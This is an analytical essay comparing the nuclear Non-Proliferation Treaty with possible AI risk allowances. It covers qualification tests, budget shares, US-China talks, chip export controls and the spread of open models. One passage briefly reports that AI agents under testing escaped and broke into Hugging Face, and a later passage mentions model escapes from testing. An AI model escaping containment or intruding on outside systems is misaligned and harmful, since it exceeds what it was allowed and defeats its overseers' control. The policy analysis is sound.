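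A treaty could instead recognize states whose companies had released an advanced model. Everybody would know which states qualified, but the test would favour countries with less cautious companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under a strict release test, Mythos would not have counted that month, while a company that released an equally dangerous model would have qualified its country. France's nuclear tests in the Sahara did not give anyone else the bomb, but releasing a model can spread the capability, since anyone can copy a model whose trained weights are public.

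A safety record seems the fairest basis for privilege, because it rewards good conduct and a newcomer could earn one. The trouble is that a few years without a catastrophe prove very little. If developers have worked for a combined $n$ years without causing one, the true yearly risk per developer could still, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Ten companies working for four years give $n = 40$, which rules out only risks above 7.5 percent per company per year. Smaller accidents are more common, so they would provide more evidence. But if the treaty counted them, a country that reported its accidents honestly would look worse than one that hid them.

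Whichever test the negotiators chose, they would also have to decide which state a model belonged to. The five governments built their own bombs, but companies build most advanced AI. An American company may employ researchers in London and train its models on Taiwanese-made chips in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

### How the date decides the list

The number of states that had exploded a nuclear device took 19 years to grow from one to five, so moving the cut-off by a few months would usually have made no difference. In AI, moving it by a few weeks might change which powers qualify.

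The table applies three tests at different dates. The two AI tests are illustrative. One is whether a state's companies had fully released a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering) that they claimed matched the best. The other is whether anyone in the country had a model as capable as Mythos.

| Test | Cut-off date | States that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
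| Exploded a nuclear device | 1 January 1949 | United States |
| | 1 January 1952 | United States, Soviet Union |
| | 1 January 1967 | The recognized five |
| | 1 January 1975 | The five and India |
| Released a leading reasoning model | 1 January 2025 | United States |
| | 1 February 2025 | United States, China |
| Has a model as capable as Mythos | 1 May 2026 | United States |
| | Late 2027 | United States, probably China, perhaps many others |

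China's place in February 2025 depends on DeepSeek-R1, which came out on 20 January. But DeepSeek had offered the public a preview the previous November, and if that counted as a release, China could have claimed a place on 1 January too.

The last row is a forecast. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programmes and uncontrolled actors will match Mythos within six to 18 months. If a model that capable became freely available, any state with enough chips to run it could claim to have one. The list could grow from one state to dozens in less time than the superpowers took to agree on the NPT's inspection article.

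An early cut-off date would recognize only the United States, and China would have no reason to accept it. A late one might recognize so many states that the status would mean little. The period between the two is short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they expect the next competitor to take a couple of years. On those estimates, a list of only the United States and China would be accurate for only about two years at any given level of capability.

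The NPT came into force more than three years after its cut-off date, and the date still made sense only because no other state had tested a bomb in the meantime. An AI treaty would probably take so long to negotiate that its original cut-off date would reflect an outdated ranking. If negotiators moved the date forward, countries just below the line would have a reason to hurry to qualify, an incentive that the NPT's drafters had removed.

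### A hundred chances in a million

Suppose governments agreed on a list anyway, and it contained two incumbents. Suppose they also set a yearly AI risk budget of a 100-in-a-million (0.01 percent) chance of a world catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative. The table compares a rule modelled on the NPT with one that divides the budget into shares.

| | NPT-style rule | Share rule |
|---|---|---|
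| Each of the two incumbents | No limit | 45 |
| All other states together | 0 | 10 |
| Highest total if everyone complies | No limit | 100 |
| Total if each incumbent creates 1,000 and the others create none | 2,000, with nobody in breach | 2,000, with both incumbents in breach |

If each incumbent created a risk of 45, the two rules would produce similar results. Their results would differ if competition pushed the incumbents to take more risk. Under the NPT-style rule, total risk could reach twenty times the world's budget even if every state kept its promise.

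The nuclear treaty allowed something like this, since it put no ceiling on the five states' arsenals. Its drafters could leave one out because they mainly wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb, which the treaty could do even as the existing arsenals grew. A risk budget fails if total risk exceeds the limit, whoever is responsible, so it has to cap the incumbents too.

The zero in the NPT-style column is also harder to apply than it looks. The NPT could forbid Sweden a bomb and still let it run reactors. But almost any capable AI system might slightly raise the risk of catastrophe, so a literal zero could ban much ordinary software. The rule would need a threshold below which risk isn't counted, much as Scher and colleagues leave training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP alone. Those exemptions would add up. If each of the 191 other members of the United Nations created an uncounted risk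 of 0.1 in a million, together they would use 19 of the 100.

The share rule lets the other states do some risky work, but not much. Divided equally, their 10 chances come to about 0.05 per state, and each incumbent gets roughly 860 times as many. Dividing the whole budget by population would give the United States about 4 chances, China 17 and everyone else 79. If those two countries were the incumbents, the share rule would give China more than twice as many chances as it would get by population, and the United States more than ten times as many.

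An allowance limits risk rather than ability, so a developer with safer methods could do more with the same share. A latecomer that somehow obtained the whole pool of 10 could do as much work as an incumbent if its methods were 4.5 times safer. Under the NPT, by contrast, a non-nuclear-weapon state can't earn the right to a bomb by designing a safer one.

### What a ceiling does to fairness

A share rule would remove one of the main procedural complaints about the NPT, that nobody checks whether the five are disarming. Under a risk budget, inspectors would have to spend most of their time on the leading AI powers, because they would pose most of the risk. Other states could also hold those powers to a number instead of a promise to negotiate.

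The unequal distribution would remain, and it would be easier to see. In this example the two incumbents may create 90 percent of the permitted risk, but almost four-fifths of the people exposed to a world catastrophe live elsewhere. These people might accept that if the incumbents shared enough of the benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews one proposal that attempts such a bargain, "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Hatz also reports the worry that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism that people have made of the nuclear regime too.

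A fixed budget makes it harder to admit newcomers. If the five had recognized India as a nuclear-weapon state in 1974, they would have lost some exclusivity but kept all their warheads. Under the share rule, a third power's allowance would have to come out of existing ones. If 10 were still kept for the remaining states and the three leaders shared the rest equally, each incumbent's allowance would fall by a third, to 30. The incumbents would therefore have a material reason to exclude even a perfectly responsible newcomer.

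### Would the incumbents agree to a cap?

The five gave up little under the NPT, but an AI budget could demand a great deal from the leaders. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. If that risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the yearly figure would be

$$\frac{-\ln(0.9)}{20} \approx 0.0053$$

or about 5,300 chances in a million. To get down to 100, developers would have to remove about 98 percent of the risk. On this estimate, an allowance of 45 would be an order to make drastic changes, even though it was the largest share available. Someone who thinks that the danger is negligible would expect the cap to cost almost nothing, but would also see little reason for having it.

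In return, the incumbents would get limits on each other, which the NPT didn't give the five nuclear-weapon states. Without an agreement, Americans and Chinese have to live with whatever risks the other country's developers take.

One of the two incumbents may want a cap more than the other. Ferguson argues that China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack, though he admits that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up. The leader has more to lose, because equal allowances would restrain the more ambitious programme first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement, which sets a common limit, would mean giving up the American lead.

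Even a generous offer from the leader may fail. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One reading, which Hatz cites, is that it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On the same reading, the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain from stopping further spread. This suggests that an AI cap is more likely when the leading states are roughly level, but that is also when each would have the most to fear from slowing down without being sure that the other would do the same.

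### Counting risk instead of warheads

Warheads are physical objects, so a government knows how many it has, even though it can hide some and outside estimates may be wrong by dozens. An AI developer has no such number for the risk its systems pose. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineers have records of past accidents and understand how aircraft usually fail. Advanced AI systems are new, change quickly and may fail in ways nobody has predicted.

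Experience would take far too long to settle the question. By the same $3/n$ rule, showing that a developer's yearly risk was below 45 in a million would take about 67,000 years of work without a catastrophe, counted across all developers with similar methods. Inspectors would have to rely on judgement instead, and competent, honest panels might disagree. If one panel estimated an incumbent's risk at 20 in a million and another at 200, the first would put the incumbent at less than half its allowance and the second at more than four times its allowance.

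The risk a developer poses also depends on what others do, whereas Russia's warhead count doesn't change when France builds a new missile. A model that can break into power grids becomes less dangerous once defenders repair the flaws it exploits. If someone else publishes a tool that helps criminals use the model, it becomes more dangerous, and the company that built it could exceed its allowance overnight without having changed anything.

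Negotiators would probably allocate something they could count, such as compute, instead of trying to measure risk directly. A state with 45 percent of the risk budget might get 45 percent of the permitted training compute. But someone would have to keep adjusting the conversion between compute and risk. Scher and colleagues would cap training at $10^{24}$ FLOP. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a capability that now needs that much compute would need only $10^{22}$ FLOP after about four years, too little for their agreement to monitor. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is harder to police than the number of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limits as methods improve.

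Whoever set the conversion rate would control the real size of every allowance. If a panel decided that a FLOP of training in an incumbent's well-guarded laboratory carried half the usual risk, that incumbent could train twice as much under the same official allowance of 45. The permanent seats and extra votes that Wasil and colleagues suggest for the leaders could therefore matter more than the shares written into the treaty.

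## How are states outside the AI frontier responding?

No government has yet had to accept or refuse an AI risk allowance. Since 2025, states outside the frontier have seen the United States and China begin formal talks about AI, faced American limits on chips and models, and received competing invitations from both powers. Their reactions give some idea of how they would respond to an allowance that favoured the leaders.

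### Talks between the two leaders

The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since November 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in California. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed on a formal dialogue between their governments, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

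During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's list of outcomes kept "artificial intelligence", as a former Indian ambassador to Beijing noted in The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*.

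*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in India's The Tribune, compares the US-China channel for AI incidents with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident, and it is unclear what each would have to report. Other countries also receive no information through the channel, even if an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory affects them.

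Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a declaration that day. Its four points, printed in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, but the declaration doesn't mention AI.

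The next day, in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't explain what they would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is what Bessent told a television interviewer.

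Trump said the United States was leading in AI, China was second, and "there really is no third place", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). At APEC he had opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI. Other governments would therefore have no say in the guardrails, but so far they would also have no duties under them. By contrast, the NPT's two main drafters wrote most of the treaty's duties for other countries.

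### The September declaration

On 21 September, two days before Xi reached Washington, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a proposal titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union were the first to sign. Besides Finland and Norway, Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

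The signatories want AI companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to one another, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. They also urge UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

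None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no agency and doesn't say which thresholds would matter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the declaration the day it launched. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, which gave the signatories an example of what they feared.

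The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among the first 20 signatories. Ireland, whose 1961 resolution led to the NPT negotiations, did sign, as did South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs. The overlap between nuclear-armed states and non-signatories may be partly a coincidence, since a government can have many reasons for not signing a declaration, and this one remains open to new signatures.

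The declaration's demands would apply to every developer of frontier models, without dividing anything into shares. Most of those developers are American or Chinese, so the leading AI powers would carry most of the burden. In the 1960s Egypt and Mexico likewise tried to put duties on the nuclear powers. States such as Latvia and Kenya can easily support testing rules that would hardly affect their own companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up for an agreement.

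### India's government and India's columnists

India is the state outside the AI frontier that matters most to the nuclear comparison, but its government and newspaper columnists have used its nuclear history differently.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI with nuclear power, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He argued that people can use either technology for destruction or for good, and that AI would lead to destruction if it became "directionless". As reported, the comparison was about the technology's power and did not concern the nuclear treaty or who may have a bomb.

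That same week India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and advanced chips. It has stayed out of the rival Chinese organization and was not among the first signatories of the September declaration. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, had recently described India as "very much wedded to strategic autonomy". India seems to be keeping several options open, and none of these actions amounts to an official complaint about an unequal AI order.

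According to the Tribune column, India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap between countries.

Whether a rule would freeze the gap depends on its design. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power and India has 10. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the leader and let India catch up. A rule that let every country grow by half would keep India at a tenth of the leader's level but widen the gap from 90 units to 135. A ban on exporting chips to India could hold it at 10 without any treaty. The argument about freezing the gap is therefore strong against export controls and against allocations based on present computing power. It is much weaker against a common ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues propose, although their draft would let companies keep models that already exceed the limit.

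The comparison with the NPT comes from columnists. Patil, of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote in *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open* in December 2023 that India was pressing the concerns of poorer countries to avoid "AI Colonialism", a lesson it had drawn from "nuclear apartheid". He also claims that the NPT shaped the nuclear order by excluding the Global South. But nearly every country in Africa, Asia and Latin America has joined the treaty, so his account fits India much better than it fits Kenya or Indonesia.

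The foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan argued just before the September summit, in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, that Delhi should welcome any US-China agreement that reduces the dangers of AI. But he worries that talks that begin with stability between the two leaders might become an effort to set rules for everyone, and that the rules might include "discriminatory technology controls against others". The former ambassador gives the same warning, based on the nuclear order, and wants India to insist on multilateral rules for frontier AI.

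Amitabh Mattoo, another Indian commentator, finds joint rule by the United States and China far-fetched. In Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026), he argues that the two would need similar goals, agreed spheres of influence and other countries willing to follow them, and that they have none of these. He thinks India should instead fear a series of small deals that are each defensible but together damage America's partners.

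The NPT's history partly supports Mattoo, since the United States and the Soviet Union never ran the world together. But one narrow shared aim was enough for them to produce a discriminatory treaty. If Washington and Beijing both came to fear small groups with powerful AI models, a similarly narrow agreement might produce the controls that Raja Mohan worries about.

### What Washington can switch off

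The controls that states outside the AI frontier have faced came from the United States alone. In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which had three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Few limits |
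| Middle | Most countries, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and Brazil | A national cap, with extra room for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule counted computing power in units of "total processing performance". Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million units through 2027. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, counted for 15,824 units, so the cap came to

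$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The cap would barely have affected a small country, but India has 1.4 billion people and wanted its own AI industry. Several NATO members, including Poland, were also in the middle tier.

The caps never applied, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that the tiers would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Mexico had feared almost the same thing about the NPT in 1967. This time the leading state itself cited the offence to other countries as a reason to abandon the hierarchy, although American chip companies had also lobbied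 hard against the rule because they feared losing sales.

Of the first 20 countries to sign the September declaration, nine had been in the top tier and eleven in the middle one, so resentment of those tiers doesn't explain who signed.

The dependence became more obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its newly introduced models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, the administration spent those months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules or transparency. The former ambassador describes the June events as a brief cut-off of foreign access to top American models, and concludes that India should avoid relying too much on American technology.

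Losing access to a model is more abrupt than losing chip imports. A country that has already received 20,000 chips can keep using them after an export ban, but a company that rents a model over the internet loses it as soon as the supplier closes the account, and cannot stockpile it beforehand. A country threatened with the loss of its nuclear supplies, as Japan was in the 1970s, also has more time to react, because a reactor runs for months on the fuel already inside it.

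Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026, requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Companies with headquarters in the United States were exempt. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Four days later Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" against American companies that built data centres abroad. The five countries faced the licence requirement because of a quarrel between Trump and Xi, not because they had done anything comparable to testing a nuclear bomb.

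### Pax Silica or Shanghai

Both powers also have something to offer. India was the tenth country to join Pax Silica, and Raja Mohan thinks membership followed naturally from its technology industry's close ties to America's. In return, according to the former ambassador, Washington expects trusted partners to keep their AI systems free of Chinese technology. Membership doesn't seem to guarantee supply, since India had already joined when June's cut-off came.

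China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. That month China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). At a BRICS summit in Delhi in September, Xi invited the group's other members, which are large emerging economies including India, to join WAICO and proposed a shared community for open-source AI. India has not joined WAICO because of its security disputes with China. The former ambassador expects India to stay out and sees WAICO as a way to advance a China-centred agenda.

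Many governments may be attracted more to Chinese models than to the Chinese organization. Developers have built more than 150,000 derivative models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil are working with Chinese models or partners. Anyone who has downloaded an open Chinese model can keep running it whatever happens between Beijing and Washington, though they still need chips and would depend on China for later versions.

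A latecomer in AI can get a fairly advanced system for free and improve it, whereas no government was giving away nuclear bombs in the 1960s, apart from China's offer to help Indonesia. An agreement that reserved the AI frontier for two states would therefore require other countries to give up something that one of the two has been giving away.

### How much is this like the 1960s?

Indian writers again fear that two great powers will settle the rules in private and present them to everyone else as finished. The Tribune column urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing do it for the world. That is sensible advice, given how the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT.

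In the 1960s, the excluded states were objecting to a treaty that would have them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nobody is asking India to renounce advanced AI. Today, India and Brazil face suppliers that decide what to sell them. The closest nuclear parallel is the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on which buyers also had no vote.

The rivalry between the United States and China is another difference from the NPT negotiations, at least for now. Raja Mohan and the Tribune column predict that the two countries' competition for markets will limit any collusion and give countries like India some leverage. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty, so a state that disliked the text could not get a better one from Moscow. Today a government that finds American terms too strict can turn to China. This leverage would shrink quickly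 if the two powers agreed on common controls.

The evidence of grievance is also fairly narrow. Much of the explicit talk of a repeated nuclear order comes from Indian commentators, who have more reason than most to think of it. They don't speak for their government, which has agreed to work with one of the powers they accuse. In the 1960s, by contrast, India's own delegates made the accusation during the NPT negotiations. Indian officials might well say what the commentators are saying now if Washington and Beijing presented a treaty with unequal allowances, but they haven't had to decide.

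### Who would welcome a deal?

In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had signed the September declaration because AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. On this reasoning, a country with no frontier developer could welcome an agreement between the United States and China even if it didn't help write it, because the agreement would lower the danger that country faces from both.

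Suppose that a deal reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe by $\Delta p$, that a catastrophe would cost a country $L$, and that the deal costs it $C$ a year in lost technology or status. The country gains if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

In the earlier example, a cap cuts each leader's risk from 1,000 chances in a million to 45, so the total for the two falls by 1,910 in a million. If a government regards a catastrophe as equal to losing 100 years of national income, the cap is worth about 19 percent of a year's income, every year. That government could rationally accept even an unfair agreement. But a government that thinks each leader creates a risk of only 10 in a million would see no gain, because both leaders would already be under the cap, and would notice only the inequality. Two countries in the same position could therefore react in opposite ways because they disagree about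 how dangerous AI is.

Countries also differ in how much they would lose from limits on frontier training. Moldova would lose little, while India would lose more because it hopes to build advanced models itself. Singapore wants the leading AI powers restrained, but it is also one of the five places that now need American licences for chips, so it would care a great deal about whether a safety agreement came with tighter export rules.

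The outsiders' gain would also depend on the leaders accepting a cap, which the NPT never put on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. No details of the guardrails that Trump announced in November have been published, so nobody can yet tell whether they would reduce the risk to third countries. The former ambassador advises Delhi to welcome whatever reduces the risk and to ask for a place in the incident-notification system. Washington and Beijing would lose some secrecy by sharing those warnings, but neither would have to give up any of its lead.

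## Would an AI risk allowance that favours today's leaders last?

The NPT has lasted more than half a century, although many of its members resent it. Both superpowers wanted it, and building a bomb required rare material that inspectors could monitor. Most of the excluded states were safer if they and their neighbours all went without the bomb, and many expected something in return for giving it up. An AI risk allowance that gave the leading states the largest shares would probably need similar support.

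Some critics think this view of the nuclear record is too generous. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that pressure and cost often restrained governments more than institutions did. American pressure ended early weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and expense discouraged Sweden and Switzerland. The regime could do almost nothing about governments determined to have a bomb and able to withstand the pressure, such as India's and Pakistan's.

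Hatz defends the comparison after reviewing 43 works that use it. She argues that it can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons aren't alike, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The critics' own history is useful in this way because it leads us to ask who would put pressure on a state that exceeded its allowance, and how long the cost of advanced AI would keep other states out.

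### Could the incumbents keep a deal?

The United States and China could probably agree on stopping others. *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (RAND, 2025) argues that neither country alone can manage the danger of a rogue group using advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Both also want to avoid starting a war by miscalculation. The United States and the Soviet Union colluded over the NPT for similar reasons.

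A share rule would also require each incumbent to limit itself, which is much harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate. But if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

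Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can lose future cooperation. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models these repeated dealings for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then chooses in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheating state would suffer too, but only the risk of detection deters a state that wants to reach AGI first.

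The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, cheating brings a one-time gain of 30, and the rival discovers the cheating after a year and ends the deal. If AGI is ten years away, a state that cheats gives up nine years of restraint, worth 90, so it is better off complying. If AGI is three years away, it gives up only two years, worth 20, so it is better off cheating. The problem is worse if both sides know the date, because each will want to cheat just before the other.

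Inspections would help, but the superpowers had trouble agreeing even on simple ones. In early 1963, their positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Khrushchev offered two or three, and Kennedy wanted at least seven. That summer they settled for a ban that still allowed underground tests. AI inspectors would need access to company data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, so the two governments would have much more to argue about.

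### Who gains from waiting

The two leading AI states also disagree about when to bargain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the American think tank Institute for Progress, call for the United States to extend its lead over China. They argue that a bigger lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. They also support verification research and preparations for diplomacy, so they want the option of a deal on better terms.

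Other Americans doubt that any deal would last. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that rules proposed by China would probably put the United States at a disadvantage. It accuses China of benefiting from trade agreements while using its national power to escape enforcement.

China suspects that the United States uses safety and security to justify holding it back. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

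China might still accept an equal cap. But if the United States offered one while keeping its chip controls, China would have good reason to see the offer as another form of the same policy. If the United States dropped the controls first, it would give up the lead that Fist and colleagues want it to bargain with.

Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, that Trump believes the United States is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing sees no way to ease off without losing when it is slightly behind. Waiting until the two countries are level might not solve this. Hatz cites a modelling study in which closely matched competitors were especially dangerous, so the point at which China felt ready to bargain might also be the riskiest.

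A frightening accident could change both governments' minds. The Foreign Affairs article points out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. It argues that the recent escapes of AI models from testing are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight, because they have not yet caused widespread damage.

### Something inspectors can watch

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, as nuclear suppliers do with plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no equivalent, and that the closest candidate, advanced chips, will not stay scarce.

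For now, chips are scarcer than this suggests. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories also struggle to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

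Enforcement can work too. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

But Chinese companies have found many ways round the American export controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move chips worth at least $160 million. The biggest loophole is renting servers abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China down.

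This objection is weaker against a risk allowance than against an export ban. A ban has to keep chips away from a country, but inspectors under an allowance only need to know who is using them and for what. If Malaysia were a member, inspectors could count the engineers' training run against China's share.

Countries that stayed out of an AI risk allowance, or barely checked compliance, would undermine it. In 2013, dozens of governments agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology. According to the Atlantic Council, some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so spyware companies moved. An AI allowance would therefore need to include the countries that host data centres as well as those whose companies train the models.

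Chips may also become less scarce. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a Chinese model, released in June 2026, that may match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. The comparison with Mythos is uncertain, since 80,000 Hours still puts China months away from a model that good. If China can train such a model on its own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as records of American exports.

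Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the danger to national security does not grow in proportion to the computing power used in training, because adversaries can get capabilities suitable for weapons in other ways. If they are right, every member could stay within its compute limit while the risk grew elsewhere. Their objection is strongest for misuse, such as using a narrow system to help design a pathogen. It matters less if the main fear is that developers will lose control of a very powerful general system, because building one currently takes a great deal of computing power.

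### How far behind are the open models?

A trained model is a file, so it could spread even if inspectors watched every chip. Rebecca Gibbons, who studied how Washington persuaded states to join the NPT, accepts that comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps show the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. But in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) also quotes the Foreign Affairs article's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

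Estimates of the delay before such a release vary. The research group Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the frontier by about three months on average. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, so this gap between countries is also a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models.

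Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind the United States. The actual gap is smaller, in large part because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's model Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

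If other states were only six months behind, an agreement that reserved a particular capability for two states would fail, because others would have the capability before most parliaments had ratified the treaty. A cap on the leaders would be less vulnerable, because followers would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. They would still catch up, but probably more slowly than they do now.

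China may help keep models scarce for its own reasons. The American Conservative also mentions reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. If it adopts them, outsiders will have fewer free models to build on, and the two incumbents will share an interest in keeping models scarce, which they don't today.

### When defiance becomes cheap

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models what happens as AI capabilities get cheaper. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it for less, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares the capability's value with its cost, so as the cost falls, more actors want a capability that the regime won't allow them to have. The regime has to keep it from them, and eventually the work may exceed what the regime can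 sustain.

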